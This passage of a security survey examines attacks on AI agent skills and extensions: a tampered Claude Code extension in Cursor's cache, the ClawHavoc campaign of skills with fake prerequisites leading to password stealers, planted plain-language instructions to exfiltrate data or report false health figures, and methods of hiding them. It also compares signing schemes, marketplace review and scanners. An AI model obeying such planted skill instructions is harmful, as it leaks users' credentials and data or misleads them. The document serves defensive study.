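Cursor removed the package, closed the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. It blocked the last of the attackers' activity on 1 November. Phorion had at first reported that the malicious package was on Open VSX, the registry from which Cursor takes third-party extensions, but Cursor found that the attack had compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's own extension. Cursor's account fits the evidence better because it explains how the package reached Cursor's users without a breach at either organisation.

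### Whether a signature check would have exposed the swap

Cursor's editor could check signatures but did not require them by default. Cursor's help page *Extensions* describes signature verification as optional and explains that enterprise teams can require a valid Open VSX signature before installation. Neither Cursor's notice of 29 October nor Rojas's account of the later update mentions signatures, so it is unclear whether any affected editor attempted the check, or whether any team that required it received the package.

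A required check of the Open VSX signature should have stopped the installation. Open VSX signs the package it accepted, and the attackers could alter the copy in Cursor's cache but had no access to Open VSX's signing key. A publisher signature from Anthropic would have exposed the change equally well, as would a provenance attestation with the hash of the genuine package. A signature from Cursor's own marketplace would have helped only if the attackers, who were already using an internal credential, could not reach the signing key or the service that used it.

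Each of these answers depends on the editor refusing packages that have no signature. Someone who controls a cache can delete a signature, even though they cannot forge one. They could also replace the public key if the editor fetches it through the same cache.

If an editor refuses extensions it can't verify, a fault in the verification process can stop users from installing them, as happened with Cursor in February 2026. *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers*, a thread on the company's forum, describes a release in which one version of the software lacked the verification component and several signature files failed to download. The editor rejected the affected extensions and rolled back others that had installed correctly. One person replied that signature verification was new in Cursor and that they had thought it was still disabled. The company soon issued a fix.

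The user who reported the fault suggested, as one fix, that the editor install extensions unverified whenever it couldn't verify them. This would have solved the user's problem, but it would also have let an attacker bypass the check by making the signature file unavailable.

Cursor's other controls relied on an extension's name or location. Teams can restrict installations to approved publishers or extension identifiers, but the tampered copy used Anthropic's identifier. Cursor also scans extensions for malware before offering them in its marketplace. The attackers wrote directly to the cache, which may have bypassed the scan, but Cursor has not explained why the scan failed to stop the package.

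The payload was ordinary code. If the attackers had altered a sentence of instructions in the same package instead, every signature discussed here would have failed in the same way.

### Signing schemes for agent extensions in late 2026

Editor extensions have the most established system. Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace signs each extension at publication, and Visual Studio Code checks the signature when a user installs it. The Open VSX registry also signs extensions and supplies the signatures as separate files. Editors built on the same code differ in how they handle a missing signature or failed verification. Red Hat's *Cannot install any extension from popular list in VS Code Editor*, a bug report about a test release of its online development environment, describes an editor that disabled the install button because the marketplace had not signed the extension. *Vscode oss can't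 verify extensions*, a 2025 post by a user of an open-source build, describes a warning that verification had failed, with "Install Anyway" as the first option.

Signing for MCP servers depends on how they are distributed. An MCP bundle packs a local server into a single file, which the format's command-line tool can sign and verify. The tool also accepts self-signed certificates. A signature made with one shows that the bundle has not changed since signing, but gives no independent evidence of who signed it. Many other servers are npm packages. npm signs every package in its registry, and users can check those signatures with a separate command. A remote server delivers no package, so the user has only its tool descriptions to verify.

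Microsoft set stricter conditions in May 2025, when it announced its plans for MCP on Windows. To appear in the Windows registry of MCP servers, a server would need a code signature, a package identity and a declaration of the privileges it requires. It also could not change its tool definitions while running. Signing alone does not prevent such changes, because a signed program can download new descriptions after its signature is checked.

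Agent cards, which describe an agent's abilities to other agents, can also be signed. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* explains how to verify a signed card in a company's computing cluster. The software checks the signature against a Sigstore certificate and confirms that the signer is the expected repository and workflow. It then looks for the signing event in the public log and extracts the SLSA provenance. These checks let a reader trace the card to a particular build, but they don't show whether the agent performs as described.

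Signing for skills is more recent. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a Sigstore-like protocol for skills as future work. NVIDIA now signs skills it publishes. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, it uses a format designed for signing AI models because that format can cover a whole directory. The signature is stored in a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top of the directory. Users download NVIDIA's root certificate and run a verification command themselves. NVIDIA points out that many registries can identify who uploaded an item, but far fewer let developers verify the item itself after download.

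When developers copy a skill to another repository, they also copy any signature file inside its folder, but not a signature kept at a registry. But developers also adapt what they copy, and the first local edit invalidates the signature, so the adapted version needs a new signature from its new owner. There is also no common standard, so a tool that looks for NVIDIA's signature file will not find the SKILL.sigstore file that haiku.skills writes.

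Several research proposals would require verification before loading. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the agent's software keeps a list of trusted signers, each with a public key and a maximum clearance. At startup it rejects a skill if the signer is not on the list, the signature does not match, or the skill's classification exceeds the clearance of either the signer or the user. It locks the list before the agent reads any outside material. This order matters for agents in particular, because an attacker could otherwise use prompt injection to try to persuade the agent to add them as a trusted signer.

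*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) hashes an agent's complete set of skills and tools into a certificate and blocks access if the set later changes. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and interface), so the operator could change the code behind the tool without invalidating the certificate. *InterSAGE* (2026) represents each skill as a signed credential tied to a particular agent, and presents this as protection against attacks like ClawHavoc, in which Koi found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. A signature alone would not provide that protection, because the ClawHavoc attackers published their own skills and could have signed them. The system would also have to refuse signers whom nobody had endorsed.

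Few of these systems reject an unsigned package by default:

| Client or scheme | Whose signature | Treatment of a package without a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's online editor (test release) | Extension marketplace | Blocks installation |
| Open-source build of Visual Studio Code | Extension marketplace | Warns, then lets the user install it anyway |
| Cursor | Open VSX | Verification is optional; enterprise teams can require it |
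| haiku.skills | Author or workflow chosen by the user | Loads it normally if the signing add-on is absent |
| NVIDIA's signed skills | NVIDIA | Depends on the user running the check |
| *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (proposal) | Signer on a locked list | Refuses to load it |

Some companies control the source of an extension instead. GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that lets a company limit plugins in Visual Studio Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to marketplaces it has approved. A similar rule would not have stopped the tampered Claude Code extension, which came from the marketplace Cursor's users were supposed to use.

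### Which signature detects which tampering

The next table assumes that the client checks each package for the expected signer's signature and rejects any package without it. "Source" means the publisher's repository, and "pipeline" means the system that builds and releases the package.

| Where the attacker intervenes | Publisher signature | Registry signature | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
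| Source: adds a harmful change before release | No, the publisher signs the altered version | No | No, but it records the commit for investigators |
| Pipeline: alters the package during the build | Only if the publisher signs elsewhere and compares the result with the source | No | Only if the package came from an unexpected source or build |
| Upload: publishes with a stolen token | Yes, unless the thief also has the signing key | No | Yes, if the client requires the official workflow |
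| Registry: replaces a stored package | Yes | Only if the intruder cannot use the registry's key | Yes |
| Cache: replaces a copy on its way to users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signatures protect best late in the chain, where a genuine version already exists for comparison. They are weakest at the source, because harmful text added there becomes part of what the publisher signs. The Amazon Q release belongs in the first row and the Cursor attack in the last. For a skill published straight from a repository, an attacker may need to intervene only at the source.

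Nothing in the table concerns the quality of the instructions. A skill with an instruction to upload the user's passwords can have a valid signature from its author, an entry in a public log and level 3 provenance. If a skill directs the agent to a web page, the signature covers the page's address but not its contents. A signer can attach a claim that someone has reviewed the text, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* limits the level of verification that each signer may assert. The signature then shows who made the claim, but the claim's value depends on how well that person can judge instructions.

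Defenders of signing reply that it makes publishers accountable. A signed release ties exact wording to an identity, so the publisher cannot later deny having released it or quietly substitute a milder version. This is useful for instructions because a dispute over a harmful skill will often depend on its exact wording. Others can also block everything from that signer. If a company's signing account is stolen, a public log helps the company find out what the thief released and when.

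A signature makes the signer more accountable when the identity behind it is harder to obtain. NVIDIA has a reputation and customers to lose, whereas anyone can easily create an email address or a new GitHub account. Cursor asks more of publishers who want its verification badge, including a website on their own domain that links to their Open VSX listing, but a determined attacker could set that up too. Someone who signs with a disposable identity can return under another name once it is blocked.

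## Marketplace review: what is checked and what has been found

A signature doesn't show whether a skill's instructions are safe, so somebody still has to review them. A marketplace is well placed to do this because it can examine a package before any user installs it. In January 2026 ClawHub examined almost nothing, and within a week of the first known malicious upload it held hundreds of skills that led users to password-stealing malware.

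### From upload to listing

Admission can have five steps, though few marketplaces use them all.

1. The publisher opens an account. The operator may ask for an email address, an account of a certain age on another service, or proof of a company or web domain.
2. The publisher uploads the package, and software scans it. Antivirus engines compare its files with known malware, pattern rules look for suspicious commands, and a language model may read the instructions.
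3. A person reads the package. An open marketplace usually reserves this step for packages that a scanner or a user has flagged.
4. The marketplace lists the package with its publisher's name and perhaps the scan results.
5. Users report problems, and the operator hides or removes what it judges harmful.

The account check mainly makes it harder to return after a ban, and some attackers have the resources to do so anyway. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes a separate campaign, TamperedChef, that spread malware inside working PDF editors. Its operators obtained a strict class of code-signing certificate through a network of shell companies registered in the United States. Whenever they lost a certificate, they got another through a different company.

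Indexes skip most of these steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied two of the largest, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and found that neither vetted its listings centrally. Both crawl public repositories, so a skill can be listed without its author submitting it.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, where it can execute commands, read files and send messages. The Hacker News reported that, in early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill for it on ClawHub. According to the software security company Snyk (2026), ClawHub did not review uploads for security.

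*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Three more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

The next day, Koi disclosed the attacks. The firm had used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and the researcher Oren Yomtov had checked every finding. Koi judged 341 skills malicious and traced 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

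Each of the 335 skills looked like an ordinary tool, such as a summariser for YouTube videos, but a section near the top falsely claimed that the skill needed a helper program. On Windows, the instructions linked to a password-protected archive on GitHub and supplied the password. Automated scanners can't inspect the contents of such an archive. This one held a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On macOS, the user had to copy a command from a web page into the terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address, then decoded a hidden line that fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

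The packages on ClawHub therefore contained no stealer, only text that led to one. For the attack to work, a person, or an agent carrying out the setup steps, only had to believe that the tool needed another program. This didn't require manipulating a model, and people who use AI tools are accustomed to installing dependencies. Antiy found the false step hidden in 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which an AI had probably written.

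Koi counted 111 malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, 34 as Polymarket bots and 28 as automatic updaters. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two had working code for searching Polymarket, with a backdoor command around line 180 that ran during an ordinary search. Three used a fake authentication tool. The last posed as a weather assistant and sent OpenClaw's file of access keys to an outside address. Someone who read only SKILL.md would have caught the false prerequisites but could easily have missed the backdoor.

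Antiy then went through the registry's history up to 5 February and counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Two of the accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them. Sixty packages from a third account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Antiy's figure includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, which may be why it exceeds the 824 that Koi reported eleven days later. Neither count measures how many people ran the malware.

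The minimum account age was a weak barrier because an attacker can open accounts and wait a week. A daily upload limit per account or a quick check by a moderator would have hindered this campaign far more. A moderator would have seen dozens of skills with names such as solana-07bcb and solana-1fuhx.

### What ClawHub changed afterwards

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for signed-in users to report a skill. According to The Hacker News, each user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports from different users. Antiy considered user reporting necessary but far from sufficient without automated analysis and a dedicated response team. Reports arrive only after people have had a chance to install the skill. The threshold also lets four accounts hide a legitimate skill, at least until a moderator intervenes.

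The VirusTotal scans began the same month. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that they use a tool built on Google's Gemini model to assess what a skill does, not only whether it matches known malware. Steinberger called the scans one layer of defence and promised more.

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes the four automated checks that ClawHub had by April. One matched code against dangerous patterns, and another searched SKILL.md for five kinds of prompt injection. A third used a language model to assess a skill's instructions together with its declared permissions, and the fourth used VirusTotal to look for known malware. Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills and found that many of the crude early malicious ones had disappeared. It also found that a supposed recovery tool for distributed systems had passed ClawHub's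 checks even though its script could download and run whatever its author's server sent.

The current audit adds scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, evaluates all the evidence. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main test is coherence, so ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, summary and requested authority fit its actual contents. The skill format does not include this comparison between description and instructions.

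ClawHub reports the result as a risk level and an audit status. The risk level shows how much power a skill has when used as intended, and the audit status indicates how the user should respond. A skill that publishes posts on a user's behalf may be rated medium risk and marked "Review" without being malicious. A "Pass" does not guarantee that a skill is safe, and OpenClaw tells users to install only what they understand and trust.

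ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because the current version of Tencent's scanner can't inspect them. This rule is sensible, but it would not have stopped ClawHavoc, whose locked archives were on GitHub and not in the packages.

People become involved mainly after a problem is found. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a severe finding can put a listing, or a publisher's whole account, on hold until somebody reviews it. If the scanners block a skill, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Banned publishers can appeal.

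### How other marketplaces admit extensions

Skills.sh has no comparable submission step. Its operator, Vercel, added scans from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Vercel has also removed skills after outside researchers reported them. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a campaign in which attackers had been copying popular coding skills since July and adding a password stealer. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh, where it was listed as passing all three security audits.

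The editor marketplaces have a more formal relationship with publishers, and both scan packages for malware. Their established checks were designed for code.

Official plugin directories come closest to curation. Anthropic accepts outside submissions to its Claude Code directory through a form and sets quality and security standards for them. A plugin enters xAI's marketplace only when someone with access to the repository merges the developer's pull request. That person can read the plugin first, but a merge doesn't prove that anyone read it closely.

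| Marketplace | What a publisher needs | Check on the package |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A GitHub account, at least a week old under the rule of February 2026 | Automated audit of instructions and code, with human review of disputed cases |
| skills.sh | A public repository | Scans by Gen, Socket and Snyk |
| Open VSX | A GitHub login, an Eclipse account and a signed agreement | Automated search for secrets, malware and imitated names |
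| Visual Studio Marketplace | A Microsoft account | Automated malware scan |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | A submission form | Approval by Anthropic |
| xAI's plugin marketplace | A pull request | Acceptance by a maintainer |

### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% to more than a third. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. A skill is malicious if its author meant harm. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, though its author may have meant no harm. A suspicious skill matches a warning pattern, but nobody has yet established why.

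The often-repeated figure of 26.1% is the share of skills found to be vulnerable. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gathered 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, then ran automated detection on the 31,132 that remained after filtering and deduplication. Such detection can't establish the author's intent. A skill may read an access key from the machine's settings to connect to a service or to steal the key.

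Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same indexes and used pattern rules and a language model to flag 4,287 of them. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment with planted fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 skills whose behaviour called for a closer look. They confirmed 157 as malicious, meaning that the skill did something harmful and showed signs of doing so by design. The registries removed all 157.

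The count is careful but probably low. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds. They also tested on Linux, where a skill like those in ClawHavoc, which relied on a person installing a fake prerequisite for Windows or macOS, might have done nothing.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh on 5 February and found critical issues in 534, or 13.4%. It counted an issue as critical if one of its detectors for prompt injection, malicious code or suspicious downloads had fired. It found security flaws of any kind in 1,467 skills, including honest authors' mistakes such as an access key left in a file, although its headline gives 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads. Staff confirmed by hand that at least 76 skills were malicious, but did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged, according to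 Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

Researchers can also disagree about individual skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, found 49 that were likely malicious, far fewer than Koi found in a registry of similar size. One of the 49, buy-anything, collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. Snyk rates direct access to money as only a medium-severity issue, so a similar skill could count as malicious in one study and risky in another.

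A few prolific attackers can account for most of the malicious skills counted. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them use a false prerequisite. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the sample that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The share of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February therefore depended heavily on how many skills two or three people had uploaded and how many of those the operator had since deleted.

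Estimates of the malicious share depend just as much on the size of the registry, which is growing quickly. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats an estimate from Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills. Koi found its 824 malicious skills when ClawHub had over 10,700 skills in total, which makes the share less than 8%. Cisco may have combined a later count of malicious skills with an earlier registry size. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a figure of about 17% from the security firm Bitdefender's analysis of skills from the first weeks.

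Later scans cover far more skills. The antivirus company ESET increased its sample from 60,000 unique skills in March 2026 to almost 900,000 in May, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The number of malicious skills it found rose from about 600 to over 3,000 while their share fell from about 1% to 0.3%, so someone could cite the same scans as evidence that the problem was growing or shrinking.

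The most recent large analysis is VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026). It covers 35,878 skills that people and services had submitted to VirusTotal, and 6,637 of them (18.5%) were malicious. This percentage doesn't measure how common malicious skills are in any marketplace, because people are more likely to submit files that worry them.

The analysis found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills. The harmful step in these was an instruction in plain language. One skill for querying World Health Organization data included an instruction to always report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria. Another, for writing sales emails, included an instruction to send a blind copy of every message, along with the research behind it, to an outside address. Snyk had reported in February that every malicious skill it confirmed contained malicious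 code. Attackers may have moved towards plain-language instructions since then, but the two companies may also classify a shell command in SKILL.md differently.

Only 90 of the 6,637 skills concealed the harmful part. In 56 of them it came after dozens or hundreds of blank lines, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages don't display, and six used invisible characters. In most of the others, a person reading the files could have seen the problem, although the wording might have made it look routine. Human review therefore looks promising, provided that reviewers open the raw file and scroll to the end.

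| Source | Sample | Date | What the study counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two indexes | January 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from the same indexes | January 2026 | Vulnerable | about 8,100 | 26.1% |
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 1 February 2026 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
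| Antiy | ClawHub's history | 5 February 2026 | Malicious, including removed skills | 1,184 | Unknown |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | 5 February 2026 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 skills | 5 February 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills on ClawHub | 2026 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |
| Help Net Security, on ESET's scan | Almost 900,000 skills | May 2026 | Suspicious | over 25,000 | about 2.8% |
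| Help Net Security, on ESET's scan | Almost 900,000 skills | May 2026 | Malicious | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted skills | October 2026 | Malicious | 6,637 | 18.5% |

According to figures from Liu and colleagues and from ESET, a skill picked at random from a large index has a well under 1% chance of being deliberately harmful. On ClawHub at the start of February, the chance was perhaps one in eight. Neither number applies directly to someone searching for a cryptocurrency tool, because attackers concentrated on those searches. ClawHub's operators released scan results for 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) but were careful not to estimate how many were malicious.

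### The precedent of voice-assistant skills

Amazon required developers to pass certification before publishing a skill for its voice assistant, Alexa. These skills were voice applications unrelated to SKILL.md, but they raised the same question of whether a mandatory review catches what it should.

For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues built 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's content or privacy rules and submitted them for certification over 15 months. Amazon certified all of them, though it rejected some at first. The researchers also submitted 381 rule-breaking applications for Google's voice assistant, and Google approved 148 (39%). The two companies had published similar sorts of rules, so the difference must have come largely from enforcement, which makes a marketplace's written policy poor evidence of what it keeps out.

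A person could have found most of the violations by using the skill, such as an improper question to a child. But an Alexa skill's code usually ran on a server controlled by its developer, so Amazon's reviewers could test the skill's behaviour but not inspect everything behind it. A reviewer of an agent skill has the whole folder, and a language model can now read each upload in seconds. ClawHub also publishes its findings, so outsiders can check them.

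Agent skills can also do more harm than Alexa skills. A bad Alexa skill could say something offensive or ask for personal information, while an agent skill can often read files and run commands with its user's permissions. A 39% approval rate would be alarming for agent skills. The skills.sh listing with three passes also suggests that several checks can fail together, so a marketplace should test its review process by submitting harmless skills that break its rules, as Cheng and colleagues did.

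### Open admission or curation

The arguments for open admission are speed and breadth. Snyk found that daily skill submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each skill, 500 would take 125 hours, the full working day of about 16 people, before anyone had looked at an update. The skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild* averaged 287 lines, so 15 minutes is not generous. A volunteer project could hardly pay for this, and Koi concluded that manual review can't keep up once a registry passes about 2,000 skills.

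Some of these uploads aren't worth a reviewer's time. Tencent found one ClawHub account that had posted 955 skills in three months, almost certainly from a template, and half of the skill files that Destefanis and colleagues collected from GitHub were exact copies. An operator could limit uploads and use hashes to avoid reviewing the same text twice, which would reduce the work without closing the marketplace to newcomers.

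Review delays also create security risks. If every update has to wait for a reviewer, fixes for dangerous instructions are delayed. Authors who don't want to wait can tell people to copy the folder straight from GitHub, bypassing marketplace review.

Curation also gives the operator power over publishers. A company that sells its own agent may have little reason to list a rival's tool, and automated scanners will sometimes raise false alarms, which can get a small developer's product removed overnight. Operators could limit the damage by publishing their rules, giving reasons for each rejection and letting publishers appeal to a person. ClawHub offers a version of these safeguards.

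It is harder to measure how much curation improves safety. Snyk's critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, but found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. This is limited evidence for curation because the 100 skills were popular, not curated. Snyk had also tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, so the clean result partly reflects that tuning.

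According to Antiy, which has helped Chinese phone makers design their review systems, app stores combine automated analysis, review before listing, manual spot checks and user reports, an approach developed over years of conflict with attackers. Skill marketplaces could do the same and reserve human review for skills where a mistake would do the most harm. They could limit new accounts to a few uploads a day at first and have a person read any skill that asks the user to install outside software or handles passwords or money. That reading rule would have sent ClawHavoc's false prerequisites to a human reviewer. It would be less effective against the malaria skill, which needed no unusual permission and had only one short harmful sentence, at the bottom of the file.

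## How well scanners detect malicious instructions

A marketplace that receives hundreds of skills a day needs a scanner, which is software that picks out the skills a person should read. A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a scanner, because a scanner that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

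### Four ways to examine a skill

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to save the finished file and then always run a backup script, which uploads the presentation to an outside server. A backup step looks like good practice, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to consider the instruction and the script together to see the harm.

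Pattern matching compares a skill's files with a list of suspicious strings, such as the usual location of a password file. It is fast, and anyone can check why it flagged a file. It might find the upload command in the PowerPoint skill, but the match would not show whether uploading was part of the skill's intended function.

Program analysis traces how data moves through a program, for instance from a file to a network connection. Conventional analysis tools examine only code, so they would miss the instruction to pass the presentation to the script.

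A language model can review a skill's instructions and scripts together to check whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. It can handle unfamiliar wording, but different models can classify the same skill differently.

A sandbox is an isolated machine in which an agent carries out the skill's task while software records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. This software would record the upload if the agent ran the script, but it cannot record anything the agent didn't do during the test.

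Static scanners examine a skill without running it, using pattern matching, program analysis or language-model review. Disguised skills often pass these scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

### Where pattern matching fails

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a static scanner to find the limits of such tools. It adds up the results of five checks, including searches for dangerous commands, for unusual data and for credentials passed to a network connection. The test set contained 2,000 harmless skills from a public collection and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. The researchers made 199 of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real skills and wrote the other 67 from scratch.

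The scanner detected 62% of the malicious skills. Its published precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 5% in the main test and about 1% in a cross-validated one. Detection varied by type of attack. The scanner caught 26 of the 28 skills that sent data to an outsider but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because the same deletion commands appear in ordinary clean-up scripts. It caught five of the 12 prompt injections, all of which contained blocks of code. The samples for each type are small, so the exact detection rates are unreliable, but a scanner that looks for code will struggle to detect attacks that don't contain any.

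Chen and colleagues also ran the scanner on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, but not on their scripts. It flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, which naturally mention passwords and attacks.

Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with Cisco's pattern-based Skill Scanner. At most 1.1% of its alarms were correct, even assuming it missed nothing. It flagged example commands in documentation, fake keys in test files and a routine command for clearing a software cache.

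A language model can check the matches before anyone sees them. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sends the model only the text around each match, which reduces the text it reads by 77%. On 1,650 skills, about 150 of them malicious, SkillGate detected 76.9% of the malicious ones with a false-alarm rate of 1.13%. Two pattern-based tools had false-alarm rates of 50.4% and 17.4% on the same skills. But two-thirds of the files matched no pattern and never reached the model, so a harmful instruction in plain, unsuspicious English could also go unchecked.

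### MalSkillBench

Most of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* use a false prerequisite, so on their own they would test little else. *MalSkillBench* also includes 27 examples from scanners' own test suites and 3,214 that a language model generated by combining known attacks with harmless skills. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and placement within the skill.

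An agent ran every generated skill in a sandbox. The researchers kept a skill if the recorded actions matched the intended harm, or if a second model judged that the attack worked. For prompt injections, they also kept skills whose attack the agent noticed and refused. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two reviewers then checked 300 of these and found all correctly labelled.

The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. They are a demanding test for scanners because popular skills often install software, run commands and use access keys for legitimate reasons. The table shows seven of the 12 scanner set-ups tested.

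| Scanner | Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Patterns and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | Patterns and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner without a language model | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
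| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many malware engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanner set-ups that used a language model detected the most attacks overall, but most of them did worse when the attack was only in the instructions. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions. Detection by Cisco's pattern-only version fell from 46.9% for code to 18.7% for instructions. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, but it also flagged almost one in four popular, harmless skills. Tencent's scanner and Cisco's model-assisted version did worst on skills that put false or biased content into the agent's answers, each catching only about a third of them.

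VirusTotal's result depends heavily on the sample. It detected 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills because it recognises the malware behind their false prerequisites. Its low count of four false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

The researchers tried pairing general code scanners with filters designed for prompt injection. When a flag from either tool was enough, some pairs caught nearly all malicious skills but also flagged most harmless ones. Requiring flags from both tools almost eliminated false alarms in the strictest pairs, but those pairs detected at most 5% of malicious skills. In the PowerPoint skill, for example, the harm lies in how the instruction uses the script, which neither kind of tool checks.

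### Program analysis across text and code

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that follows data from the instructions into the scripts and back:

1. A language model translates each step in SKILL.md into statements from a short list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data. Advice on formatting produces no statement.
2. Ordinary software checks the statements and returns faulty ones to the model for correction.
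3. The software joins the statements and the skill's scripts into one graph, which shows where each operation gets its data.
4. It labels the data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. The labels follow the data through the graph.
5. Fixed rules raise an alarm when a dangerous combination appears, such as sensitive data reaching a network operation.

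For the PowerPoint skill, the graph connects the presentation to the backup script and the script to the outside server. The scanner flagged this skill with all five language models the researchers tried. Two rule-based scanners passed it, and three model-based ones either missed it or gave different verdicts depending on the language model used.

The full test used 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, all checked by hand. The malicious skills came from two earlier research collections, including Liu and colleagues'. The harmless ones came from the same collections and from ClawHub's most-installed skills. The scanner detected an average of 95.2% of the malicious skills across the five models, and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

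The choice of language model still affects the results, although most verdicts no longer come from the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scanner detected 89.7% of malicious skills with 12% false alarms. With GPT-5.4, it detected 95.7% with 29% false alarms. The choice of model affected Tencent's scanner more, with detection ranging from 61.5% to 94.0% on the same skills.

In a separate check of 400 instruction steps, the models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% correctly, so the translation of a 20-step skill will often contain at least one mistake. The list of operations also has no entry for giving the user false information, so the skill that falsely reported zero malaria would probably pass.

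### Running the skill in a sandbox

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a sandbox that assesses a skill by its actions. When the agent opens a file that normally holds secrets, the sandbox replaces the real contents with a marker and tracks that marker through later files, programs and messages. It raises an alarm if marked data is sent to an address not on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

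Tracking the data matters because many harmless skills both read a settings file and use the network. Turning the tracking off barely changed detection but raised false alarms from 2% to 16%.

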